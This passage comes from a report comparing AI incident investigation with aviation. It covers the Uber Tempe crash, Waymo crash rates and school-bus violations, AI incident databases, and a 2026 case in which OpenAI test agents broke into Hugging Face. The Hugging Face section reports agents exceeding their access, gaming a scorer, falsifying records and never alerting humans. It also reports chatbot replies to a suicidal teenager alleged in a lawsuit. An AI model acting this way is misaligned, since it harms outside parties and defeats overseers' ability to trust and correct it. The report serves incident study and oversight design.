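| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Emergency detected, braking held back |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alarm, plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

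The sensors detected the woman when she was more than 100 metres away, but the software could not correctly predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate her speed and treated her as stationary. When it briefly kept classifying her as a vehicle or bicycle, it predicted that she would stay in her lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

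The braking rules made things worse. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so the software delayed braking for one second after detecting an emergency, without alerting the operator. If, after that delay, braking within its limit of 7 metres per second squared could no longer prevent a crash, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when it detected the emergency. If it had immediately braked at the software's limit, which real brakes cannot quite do, it would have hit her at about 17 mph.

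An inward-facing camera showed the operator looking down for five of the last six seconds, and phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn, rarely checked the camera footage, and switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving. The logs explain the failure in far more detail than the 13 quantities recorded on USAir Flight 427, but the board still had to judge which cause to put first.

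Uber's cars had driven an 11-mile loop about 50,000 times. By the rule applied earlier to Concorde, even 50,000 trips without a death would show only that the risk was probably below one in 17,000 trips. American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, or roughly one per seven million trips around that loop. The test programme was therefore far too small to show whether the car was as safe as a human driver.

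Uber stopped road tests the next day. When it resumed in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two employees in each car and a camera that set off a chime if the driver looked away. The revised software kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked hard as soon as it detected an emergency. Uber simulated the crash and reported that the new version would have avoided it. That result is encouraging but limited, because the engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent.

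The NTSB also asked the federal road safety regulator to require safety assessments, which were then voluntary, from anyone testing such cars. It criticised Arizona for having had, before the crash, no application process that examined safety, and for not creating one afterwards.

### A duty to report crashes

That regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes since 2021. The current rules, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. They cover automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises.

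A company must report a crash if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds beforehand until the crash ended. The Tempe operator disengaged Uber's software 0.02 seconds before impact, so a rule that applied only if the system was on at the moment of collision would not have covered that crash. The company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, companies must also report crashes after which a vehicle needs towing within five days, and lesser crashes, generally those causing more than $1,000 of damage, monthly. Failing to report can cost up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

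NHTSA publishes the reports on its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, with a long list of cautions. The most important is that companies do not have to disclose how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so the data show how many crashes were reported but not the crash rate. Some makers of driver assistance systems learn of a crash only if the owner complains, while others receive data from the car almost immediately. A company that monitors its cars closely can therefore look more dangerous than one that does not.

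The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, also had too little mileage data. It could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, the one company whose mileage was available. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS researchers estimated that only 22 per cent of 736 reported crashes were serious enough to count as police-reportable. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or about 1.3 per million.

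### Waymo's rates and the human comparison

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its mileage voluntarily. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Its more detailed rates cover the 220.6 million miles driven by the end of March.

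| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.06 | 1.11 | −95% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it files with NHTSA, regardless of fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records and mileage estimates for the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo's analysts then give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Location matters because the human benchmark is 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix.

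People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure on the assumption that 32 per cent go unreported. Without this adjustment, which critics could reasonably distrust, the benchmark falls to about 2.7 and Waymo still has 73 per cent fewer injury crashes. The serious-injury figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 50 expected of human drivers. Waymo could easily have had three by chance even if its underlying rate predicted eight, but eight would still be less than a fifth of the 50.

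Deciding which human drivers to compare Waymo with is harder. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and people driving old cars without modern safety features. Waymo's advantage would presumably be smaller against a sober, alert driver in a new car. The company agrees that this comparison would be useful but says nobody has reliable figures for how many miles such drivers cover. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates rise late at night.

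Another limit, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), is that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo's main cities also have little snow. At the national average, human drivers would cause only two or three deaths in 220 million miles, which is too few for a useful comparison of deaths alone. The figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the average driver on the streets where they operate, but they do not establish the same for other companies' cars or for highways.

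### The school buses

Crash rates also miss dangerous driving that hurts nobody. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped briefly near a school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arm out, then drove around it as children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation. According to The Independent's *Waymo under investigation after report self-driving taxis didn’t stop for school bus* (2025), officials reasoned from the fleet's exposure, about two million miles a week, that the cars had probably done the same thing before without anyone noticing.

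School officials supplied the missing cases. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that by 1 December, Waymo had received 20 citations for passing school buses in Austin since the school year began, and Atlanta's schools knew of six cases. Waymo had finished a software update on 17 November, and in December it issued a recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children were boarding and leaving buses, but Waymo refused.

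The update does not seem to have been enough. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the known violations came after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Later changes may have solved the problem, but schools close for the summer, so the cars would have met far fewer buses for part of that time.

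The NTSB is also investigating. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the agency's preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it during the same stop. We can't tell whether Waymo's cars were worse than the traffic around them without knowing how often human drivers pass stopped school buses per mile.

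Both agencies are also looking into a collision in Santa Monica that month. A child ran into the road from between two cars near a school, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. The order required Waymo to report this crash, but it does not cover a car that passes a bus without touching anyone, so the school-bus problem came to light mainly because a school district kept count. People noticed that hazard, traced it and attempted a repair before anyone died, then found from further counts that the repair had fallen short.

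### A database modelled on aviation

For most AI systems, the main public records of failures are databases of news reports, because the failures rarely involve a physical crash and few of the systems are monitored by an outside body such as a school district. The best known is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which the researcher Sean McGregor started with support from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group. He modeled it on aviation's shared accident records and hoped developers would use it to avoid repeating one another's mistakes.

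*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how reports enter the database. Anyone can submit a published report through a web form. Editors review it before adding it to the database, which groups reports of the same event as one incident. An incident must be an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, and contributors need only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred. The editors therefore check whether a published source supports the claim. They do not inspect the system and, unlike accident investigators, cannot make a company hand over its logs.

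When Richards and colleagues downloaded the database on 10 March 2025, it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with one to 58 reports per incident. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents for 2024, up 56 per cent from 149 for 2023.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a similar public tracker called the AI Incidents Monitor, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs another called the AI Incident Tracker. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions and categories these trackers use.

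| Record | What it includes | Source of cases | How it sorts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm and near harm | Public submissions of published reports, reviewed by editors | Several competing schemes, none applied to every entry |
| OECD monitor | Events that led to harm, including breaches of rights | News outlets judged reputable | By the OECD's own definition of harm |
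| MIT tracker | Incidents already in the AI Incident Database | The AI Incident Database | By cause, and by 7 areas of risk with 24 subdivisions |

A Waymo car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone could enter the AIID as a near harm, but it would be hard to fit into the OECD's definition. Laws on reporting AI incidents use even narrower definitions. The MIT tracker makes the AIID's contents easier to analyse but lacks any incidents the AIID has missed. Because all three sources depend heavily on press reports, agreement between them is weaker evidence of a trend than it appears.

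### What the records can and cannot teach

News articles rarely explain what went wrong inside a system. The Tempe crash is an exception because the NTSB published a full investigation. The researcher Carl Macrae used public reports on that crash to identify 24 sources of risk. Most entries in the AIID have no such investigation.

The AIID's editors tried to fill the gap by recording official responses from the companies involved. Richards and colleagues found 163 reports tagged as responses, attached to 48 incidents. Only five were official statements from a developer or user of the system, and none had enough technical detail for another company to learn from. Google, for example, acknowledged that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical images and said it was working on a fix.

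The three researchers argue that the database is better suited to studying how people and institutions react when AI causes harm. Many of the tagged responses came from victims, parents and lawmakers. After students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates, the entries recorded parents organising, police struggling to find the images, and state politicians promising new laws. Incidents in which nobody could identify the AI's maker or user often drew the strongest public reaction.

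They also found that knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. A single organisation had both built and deployed the system in 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those with a response. The finding is tentative because it rests on 48 incidents, and the editors began tagging responses only in 2023 and did so inconsistently. The comparison still suggests that bad publicity alone often fails to make a large company explain itself. In several of the cases where companies changed something, a court or regulator had pressured them.

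### Press coverage decides what enters

Reporters favour events that are surprising or controversial, and almost all the AIID's reports are in English. Harms that nobody has yet described clearly seldom become news stories. Which published stories enter the database depends on a few energetic contributors. In the study by Richards and colleagues, one contributor said they stopped looking for more reports on an incident when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. Seven incidents in the database concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound. The researchers warn that this focus may partly reflect the interests of the small team of editors who submitted many of the reports.

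Companies' own monitoring would catch some, but not all, of what the press misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Those were failures in running a service, which engineers can usually measure. But an applicant who wrongly loses a job because software ranked them too low may never learn that there was anything to report.

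### One incident or thousands?

Annex 13 ties an aviation accident to one aircraft on one flight. But software can repeat the same fault in thousands of places at once, and whether to count that as one incident or many is an open problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

The AIID doesn't count incidents consistently. Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist and sexist messages within a day of its release in 2016, and the database counts them all as one incident. By contrast, it lists 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes. A crash happens at a particular time and place and gets its own news story, while a chatbot's offensive messages tend to be covered in a single story. The number of entries therefore partly reflects how journalists divide up events.

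The Waymo case could be counted as one software defect, as 26 violations known to two school districts by December 2025, or as more than 3,000 recalled cars. An engineer needs the number of distinct faults, because each one needs a repair. Someone estimating harm needs the number of events and the number of people affected. A database could record all three by giving each fault its own entry and listing the known events under it, though contributors would often have to guess whether two events shared a cause.

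### Incidents double while use triples

The third problem is the lack of an exposure figure, a measure of how much people use the systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a database records 100 chatbot incidents in one year and 200 in the next, while use grows from one billion conversations to three billion. Recorded incidents have doubled, but the rate per billion conversations has fallen by a third, from 100 to about 67.

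Even this assumes that the database records the same share of failures each year, because the count, like that of pilots' confidential reports, also depends on how many failures people record. If *r* is the share recorded in the second year divided by the share recorded in the first, the failure rate is multiplied by 2 ÷ (3 × *r*) from the first year to the second. The table shows three possibilities, also invented, that all produce 100 recorded incidents in the first year and 200 in the second.

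| Share of failures recorded | Actual failures, year 1 | Actual failures, year 2 | Change in failures per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 10,000 | 20,000 | Down by a third |
| Rises from 1% to 2% | 10,000 | 10,000 | Down by two-thirds |
| Falls from 1% to 0.5% | 10,000 | 40,000 | Up by a third |

Chatbots have become safer per conversation in the first two cases and more dangerous in the third. The dividing line is *r* = 2/3, so inferring a safety trend from the raw counts requires knowing whether the share of failures recorded has fallen by more than a third. That share could fall if journalists lose interest as failures become familiar, or rise if newspapers assign more reporters to AI.

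Developers know how many conversations their products handle and could publish the totals, as Waymo publishes its miles. The total alone might still mislead, because a conversation with someone in distress carries much more risk than a request for a recipe. If low-risk conversations grew fastest, the overall failure rate would fall even if the risk to vulnerable users stayed the same. Waymo handles a similar problem by giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and a chatbot developer would need to count its riskier conversations separately.

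## The 2026 Hugging Face breach: an AI failure that was noticed and traced

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets that other people publish. Both companies had kept logs, and by the end of August each had published a detailed account, as had three outside researchers whom OpenAI let read its transcripts. These records are much fuller than the news stories behind most entries in the AI incident databases.

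### What the victim could see

Hugging Face cut off the intruder on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate real alarms from daily noise, had connected several signals that pointed to an intruder. The company found thousands of actions spread over many short-lived sessions and concluded that AI agents had carried them out. It did not know which model the agents used, but supposed that somebody had either tricked a commercial model into ignoring its rules or used an open model that had none.

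Staff first gave the intruder's commands to commercial AI models for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on their own computers. Hugging Face said this let them finish in hours work that would usually take days.

On 27 July Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The accompanying replay lists 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes the company as explaining that staff rebuilt the list from logs on an outside computing service the agents had used. The list therefore covers only the actions they could recover. Most of the listed actions failed, Fortune (2026) reported. A Hugging Face employee noticed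 that whenever an agent issued a command that could have destroyed something in the company's cloud systems, it asked only for a simulation.

The company later corrected its account of how long the intrusion lasted. The recovered actions span about four and a half days, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July (UTC). But according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents were inside Hugging Face's own systems for only about two and a half of those days. Dubach points out that the duration determines which logs investigators need to search and which protections were in force at the time.

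### One event, two investigations

OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's announcement. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached any of its data. Two days later, OpenAI's own security monitoring flagged unusual account activity in its research systems. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit flaws in software.

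OpenAI's technical report describes how OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and they contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test with some safeguards reduced. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and a more capable unreleased model.

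This was partly luck. The alert of 19 July came from agents interfering with OpenAI's own network, and the company says this interference did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left that network alone, OpenAI might have taken much longer to suspect its own test. The server name in Hugging Face's evidence also pointed to the answer, but someone still had to recognise what it meant.

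### The warnings OpenAI already had

In its July announcement OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July. In August, however, the technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described three earlier occasions on which its staff had noticed part of the problem:

- In late May, a team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it should not have. The first such message dated from 12 May, when an agent stuck on a training task left a note asking others for a missing file.
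- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about agents probing the internal network. Staff linked it to ExploitGym and to an improvised message board. The people on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and put it out of action. Staff found the next day that agents had gained administrator's rights over it.

After the third, OpenAI took the service offline, closed the known hole and told the software's maker about it. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board and internet access again. The repair fixed one flaw but did not address the agents' persistence in looking for others, much as the Comet's modifications in the spring of 1954 addressed everything except the cabin.

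OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance, but concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. The United crew's 1974 warning did not reach other airlines, and the late May warning does not seem to have reached everyone who needed it even within one company.

### Three people, six days

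OpenAI agreed on 29 July to an outside investigation by the non-profits METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the resulting report. The agreement set seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid anything or worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed.

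The three researchers worked on OpenAI's premises because the transcripts were confidential. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits, because the first sets of data were too incomplete.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Entries from the message board | Share of the agents' board activity covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later about 280 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | Unknown |
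| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | About 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A little over 90% |

For the early visits, OpenAI's staff had picked out transcripts that showed signs of the intrusion. For the third, they ran a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board. The researchers then checked this set by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and the probable author of six more, but could not trace the remaining one.

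The researchers infer that the agents in their set produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. With one miss in a sample of 100, the true gap could be as large as about 5 per cent, so the sample alone supports "over 95" better than "well over 95". The test is also weaker evidence about any agent that joined the attack without using the board. The researchers found other channels of communication but judged that these carried only a small part of the traffic. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the agents had falsified small parts of the record, and an early automated scan had missed these changes.

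Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which language models process text), so the researchers had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise them. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free computing for this work. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers could check only a sample by hand.

The researchers list several reasons for caution. The analysis agents made mistakes that went uncorrected for some time. They tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, which may have made its behaviour look more reasonable or impressive than it was. The analysis agents might also have been deceptive, since GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. The researchers noticed no lies but doubt that they would have caught them. They could have reduced the last two risks by repeating the main searches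 with another developer's model. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 shows that this was practical.

### Why the agents attacked

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face, seeing the attack from outside, had described a single "autonomous agent framework", and its logs could not have shown how the group had formed.

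In July both companies thought the agents were trying to steal the test answers. In August Wijk and colleagues concluded that most wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Many agents already had a string of characters that would count as the right answer, but they wrongly assumed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained it in the permitted way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score. An analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour found that about 60 per cent mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30 per cent mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' attempts. The researchers warn that these two motives were hard to separate and that they had no time to inspect the classifications closely.

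OpenAI's evidence on impossible tasks is stronger. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe computer systems and to communicate without permission had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model. It names four contributing patterns: "reward hacking" (getting a good score in an unintended way), persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals.

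These findings cover the circumstances of the attack better than its causes. An experiment could separate the possible causes, for instance by giving the same model only solvable tasks, or impossible tasks with no other agents to talk to. But the outside researchers could not run the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. Their investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions.

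The transcripts show that agents cannot be counted on to raise the alarm about one another. A search of the whole set found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but no agent did.

### How this compares with a crash investigation

The researchers had access that outsiders rarely get at an AI company, but a crash investigator would have found the terms restrictive.

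| | US air crash investigation | METR and Redwood's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting it | The law requires the NTSB to investigate | OpenAI chose to allow it |
| Getting evidence | The NTSB can compel people to testify and hand over records | The researchers could ask for data |
| Questions | Anything that bears on the cause | Seven, agreed with OpenAI |
| Money | Public funds | No fee, but free computing from OpenAI |
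| The thing that failed | Engineers examine it and can test parts that survive | The researchers could not run the main model |
| Publication | The board decides, though the law bars it from releasing cockpit sound | OpenAI could remove any information that was not public |
| Remedies | The board recommends changes and the FAA must reply | Outside the agreed scope |

The researchers' lack of legal powers limited the evidence they first received. On 3 August they proposed a fuller set of data, but OpenAI replied that assembling it would take too long and went ahead with the existing data. The researchers' next draft warned that important events might be missing. OpenAI then checked their estimate, confirmed that they had seen only about 30 per cent of the activity, and invited them back to study a fuller set. Their main leverage seems to have been their freedom to publish their doubts. That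 works on a company that wants a credible report, but a company with something to hide could have ended the exercise after the first visit.

The limited scope may matter more. After the Potomac collision, the NTSB began its statement of cause with an FAA decision about a helicopter route. The comparable questions here are why staff let the test continue on 27 June and why the people in charge did not hear about the sighting in late May. Only OpenAI has examined these questions, with advisers it retained, including the security company CrowdStrike. It says its review continues. The outside researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm it.

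In METR's copy of the report, Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. They knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and this influenced some judgment calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Crash investigators also depend on companies, as the NTSB did on Boeing's aerodynamic models and engineers in the 737 case, but Boeing could not remove anything from the board's final report.

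The researchers' private report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, so they paraphrased some of the rest. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it, but readers cannot check this. In aviation, the investigators rather than the manufacturer decide what to leave out.

In other respects the AI investigators were better off. No flight recorder could show what USAir 427's pilots were thinking or which pedal they pressed, while the transcripts include much of each agent's reasoning as written text. That text may not be a complete or faithful account of what drove the behaviour, but it provides far more than a voice recorder does. A model is also much easier to test again than a wrecked aircraft, because engineers can put the model in the same situation thousands of times. OpenAI says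 it has moved the main model into restricted storage, so somebody could still test it, as engineers tested the valve from Flight 427.

Publication was also quick. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI had promised a report without giving a date. Both reports came out on 26 August, 44 days after the intrusion ended. The NTSB took almost a year to publish its report on the Potomac collision, though it answered many more questions.

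Carl Macrae has long treated air accident investigators as a model for other fields. In 2014 he and Charles Vincent argued that health care needed a permanent investigator, independent of hospitals and regulators, to look for causes shared across the system. England set one up in 2017, though it gained full legal independence and powers only in 2023. In his study of the Tempe crash, Macrae applied the same approach to an AI system, examining organisations and culture as well as software.

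A permanent investigator of this kind could have asked OpenAI for its internal messages about the May, June and July warnings and compared them with practice at other developers. It would need staff who can analyse millions of lines of transcript, and it would have to protect trade secrets and details that would help attackers. Lessons about the model that led this attack may become outdated faster than lessons about an aircraft, because airlines fly the same design for decades, whereas OpenAI had withdrawn the model within two weeks. Lessons about unsolvable tests, shared systems and ignored alarms should last longer, and learning them requires an investigator with access to the organisation.

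### How long other incidents stayed hidden

Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days, but other incidents in 2026 took much longer to come to light. The dates below for OpenAI's agents come from its own reports and from Willison's notes on OpenAI's 5 August talk at the Black Hat security conference, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) identified Modal, a cloud computing company. Sophos, a security company, described the incidents at Anthropic, another AI developer.

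| Incident | Began | First noticed | Made public | Delay from start to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations during tests | April (the earliest) | Late July, by Anthropic | Late July | About 3 to 4 months |
| OpenAI's agents start leaving one another messages | 12 May | Late May, by an OpenAI team | 5 August | 85 days |
| Agents in training use leaked Hugging Face credentials | 13 May | Date not given | 26 August | 105 days |
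| Agents take control of an internal OpenAI service | 26 June | 5 July, by OpenAI staff | 5 August | 40 days |
| Agents use a Modal customer's application as a base | 9 July | During the investigations in July | 29 July | 20 days |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July, by Hugging Face | 16 July, with OpenAI named on 21 July | 5 days, or 10 to the naming of OpenAI |

Only the Hugging Face break-in became public within a week, and in that case an outside victim was monitoring its own systems and chose to disclose the attack, whether or not the law required it to. OpenAI does not consider the use of leaked credentials in May to be connected to the July attack. The May incident still looks like a near miss, since agents had used other people's credentials on the same company's site.

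The table can include only incidents that somebody found, so it probably understates the usual delay. It also leaves out cases without a clear starting date. In one such case, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model left its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and OpenAI described the incident the day before it named its models in the Hugging Face attack.

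In most of these cases the evidence already existed. Anthropic's transcripts had recorded its models' break-ins since April, but nobody recognised them until OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident led staff to review 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. Unlike cabin fumes, transcripts last, so a developer that keeps them can discover a failure months later if someone has a reason to look.

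Through the review, one company also learned from another in about ten days. The review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. Few counts of AI incidents include the total number of runs. With so few incidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 16,000 to one in 230,000, and the estimate assumes that the review caught every case. Even so, another developer could run the same search and compare results.

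### What an incident record must contain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups. They can lie in the system, such as its training; in the context, such as misleading text the agent reads while working; or in the agent's reasoning, such as a misunderstood request. The Hugging Face case involved all three, because the model was trained to be persistent, was given tasks it could not solve, and had a false belief about the scorer. To tell such causes apart, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about the agent's tools.

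A later paper, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), argues that a report should describe the whole path that led to the incident, because an agent's failure builds up over many steps. This includes where any outside data came from and how far the agent was acting on its own. The table compares these requirements with what investigators had in the Hugging Face case. The last row is an addition from aviation, where investigators routinely examine the decisions of airlines and controllers.

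| What to keep | What it can show | What investigators had |
|---|---|---|
| Everything each model received and produced, including its reasoning | What the agent knew and why it acted | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| The time of each action | Which event came first | Only approximate start and end times for each transcript |
| The source of outside data, and messages from other agents | What influenced the agent | Most of the traffic on the main message board |
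| The model's version, settings and safeguards | Whether a protection was missing | OpenAI's description, with some details withheld |
| The agent's tools and permissions | What it was able to reach | OpenAI's description, without direct access to its systems |
| How long the agent ran without a person's approval | Whether anyone could have stepped in | Start and end times, with the agents' budgets withheld |
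| What staff saw and decided | Why nobody stopped it | OpenAI's own account |

The missing times resemble the missing rudder position data on the 737s. OpenAI told the researchers that it could not recover when each action happened with the time and computing power available. So the researchers looked for moments when an agent had happened to see a clock, and estimated the times in between from the number of steps. Their checks suggested the estimates were mostly accurate, but storing a time with every action would have taken very few resources.

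Public records contain far less. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 records of events involving AI agents that people disclosed between 2022 and 2026, and labelled what was missing from each. Of 336 records in which a generative AI agent had acted, 81 (24 per cent) involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating that share as a measure of risk, because it depends on how many demonstrations by security researchers are in the collection.

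Complete logs take up a lot of storage and can hold users' private information, which data protection law requires companies to keep to a minimum. *Beyond Predictable Paths* leaves open how to balance complete records against storage and privacy, and how to shrink the logs while still preventing anyone from altering them. OpenAI and Anthropic also let some approved customers use their models without the company storing any data, unless the law requires it. After an incident involving such a customer, the developer may have no transcript to examine. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests that strict rules on who qualifies could at least make some incidents, such as deliberate misuse, less common. It also suggests keeping logs longer for agents doing work where failures are more likely or would be more severe, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

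## Chatbots and suicide: a visible death with a disputed cause

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high-school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had used OpenAI's ChatGPT regularly since September 2024, and the conversations were preserved, as the agents' transcripts were in the Hugging Face case. His parents and OpenAI both rely on that record in court but draw opposite conclusions from it.

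### What the Raine family alleges

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that their son Adam first used the chatbot for homework and by late autumn was writing to it about anxiety and suicide. The Raines allege that from January 2025 it gave him information about methods and that it later offered to draft a suicide note. They also allege that when he wrote that he wanted his family to notice his plans and stop him, it urged him to keep the plans hidden.

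The family blames the design of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which stored personal details between conversations, imitated human empathy, tended to flatter users and agree with them, and was available at any hour. The family also points to two changes in OpenAI's written rules for the chatbot. Until May 2024, the rules required it to refuse requests about self-harm. OpenAI then instructed it to keep talking to users who raised the subject, without encouraging self-harm. In February 2025, OpenAI took self-harm off its list of banned content and asked for "extra care" instead. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The timing fits the family's claim, but a teenager whose distress was deepening for other reasons might also have written more each month.

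The lawyers also compare two test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5, a later model. GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5 per cent in conversations with several turns. OpenAI also chose harder conversations for the second test, so length alone may not explain the drop. On the day the Raines sued, however, the company wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The single-question test did not include long conversations. Downer describes the same kind of gap between testing and real use in aviation.

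### What OpenAI answers

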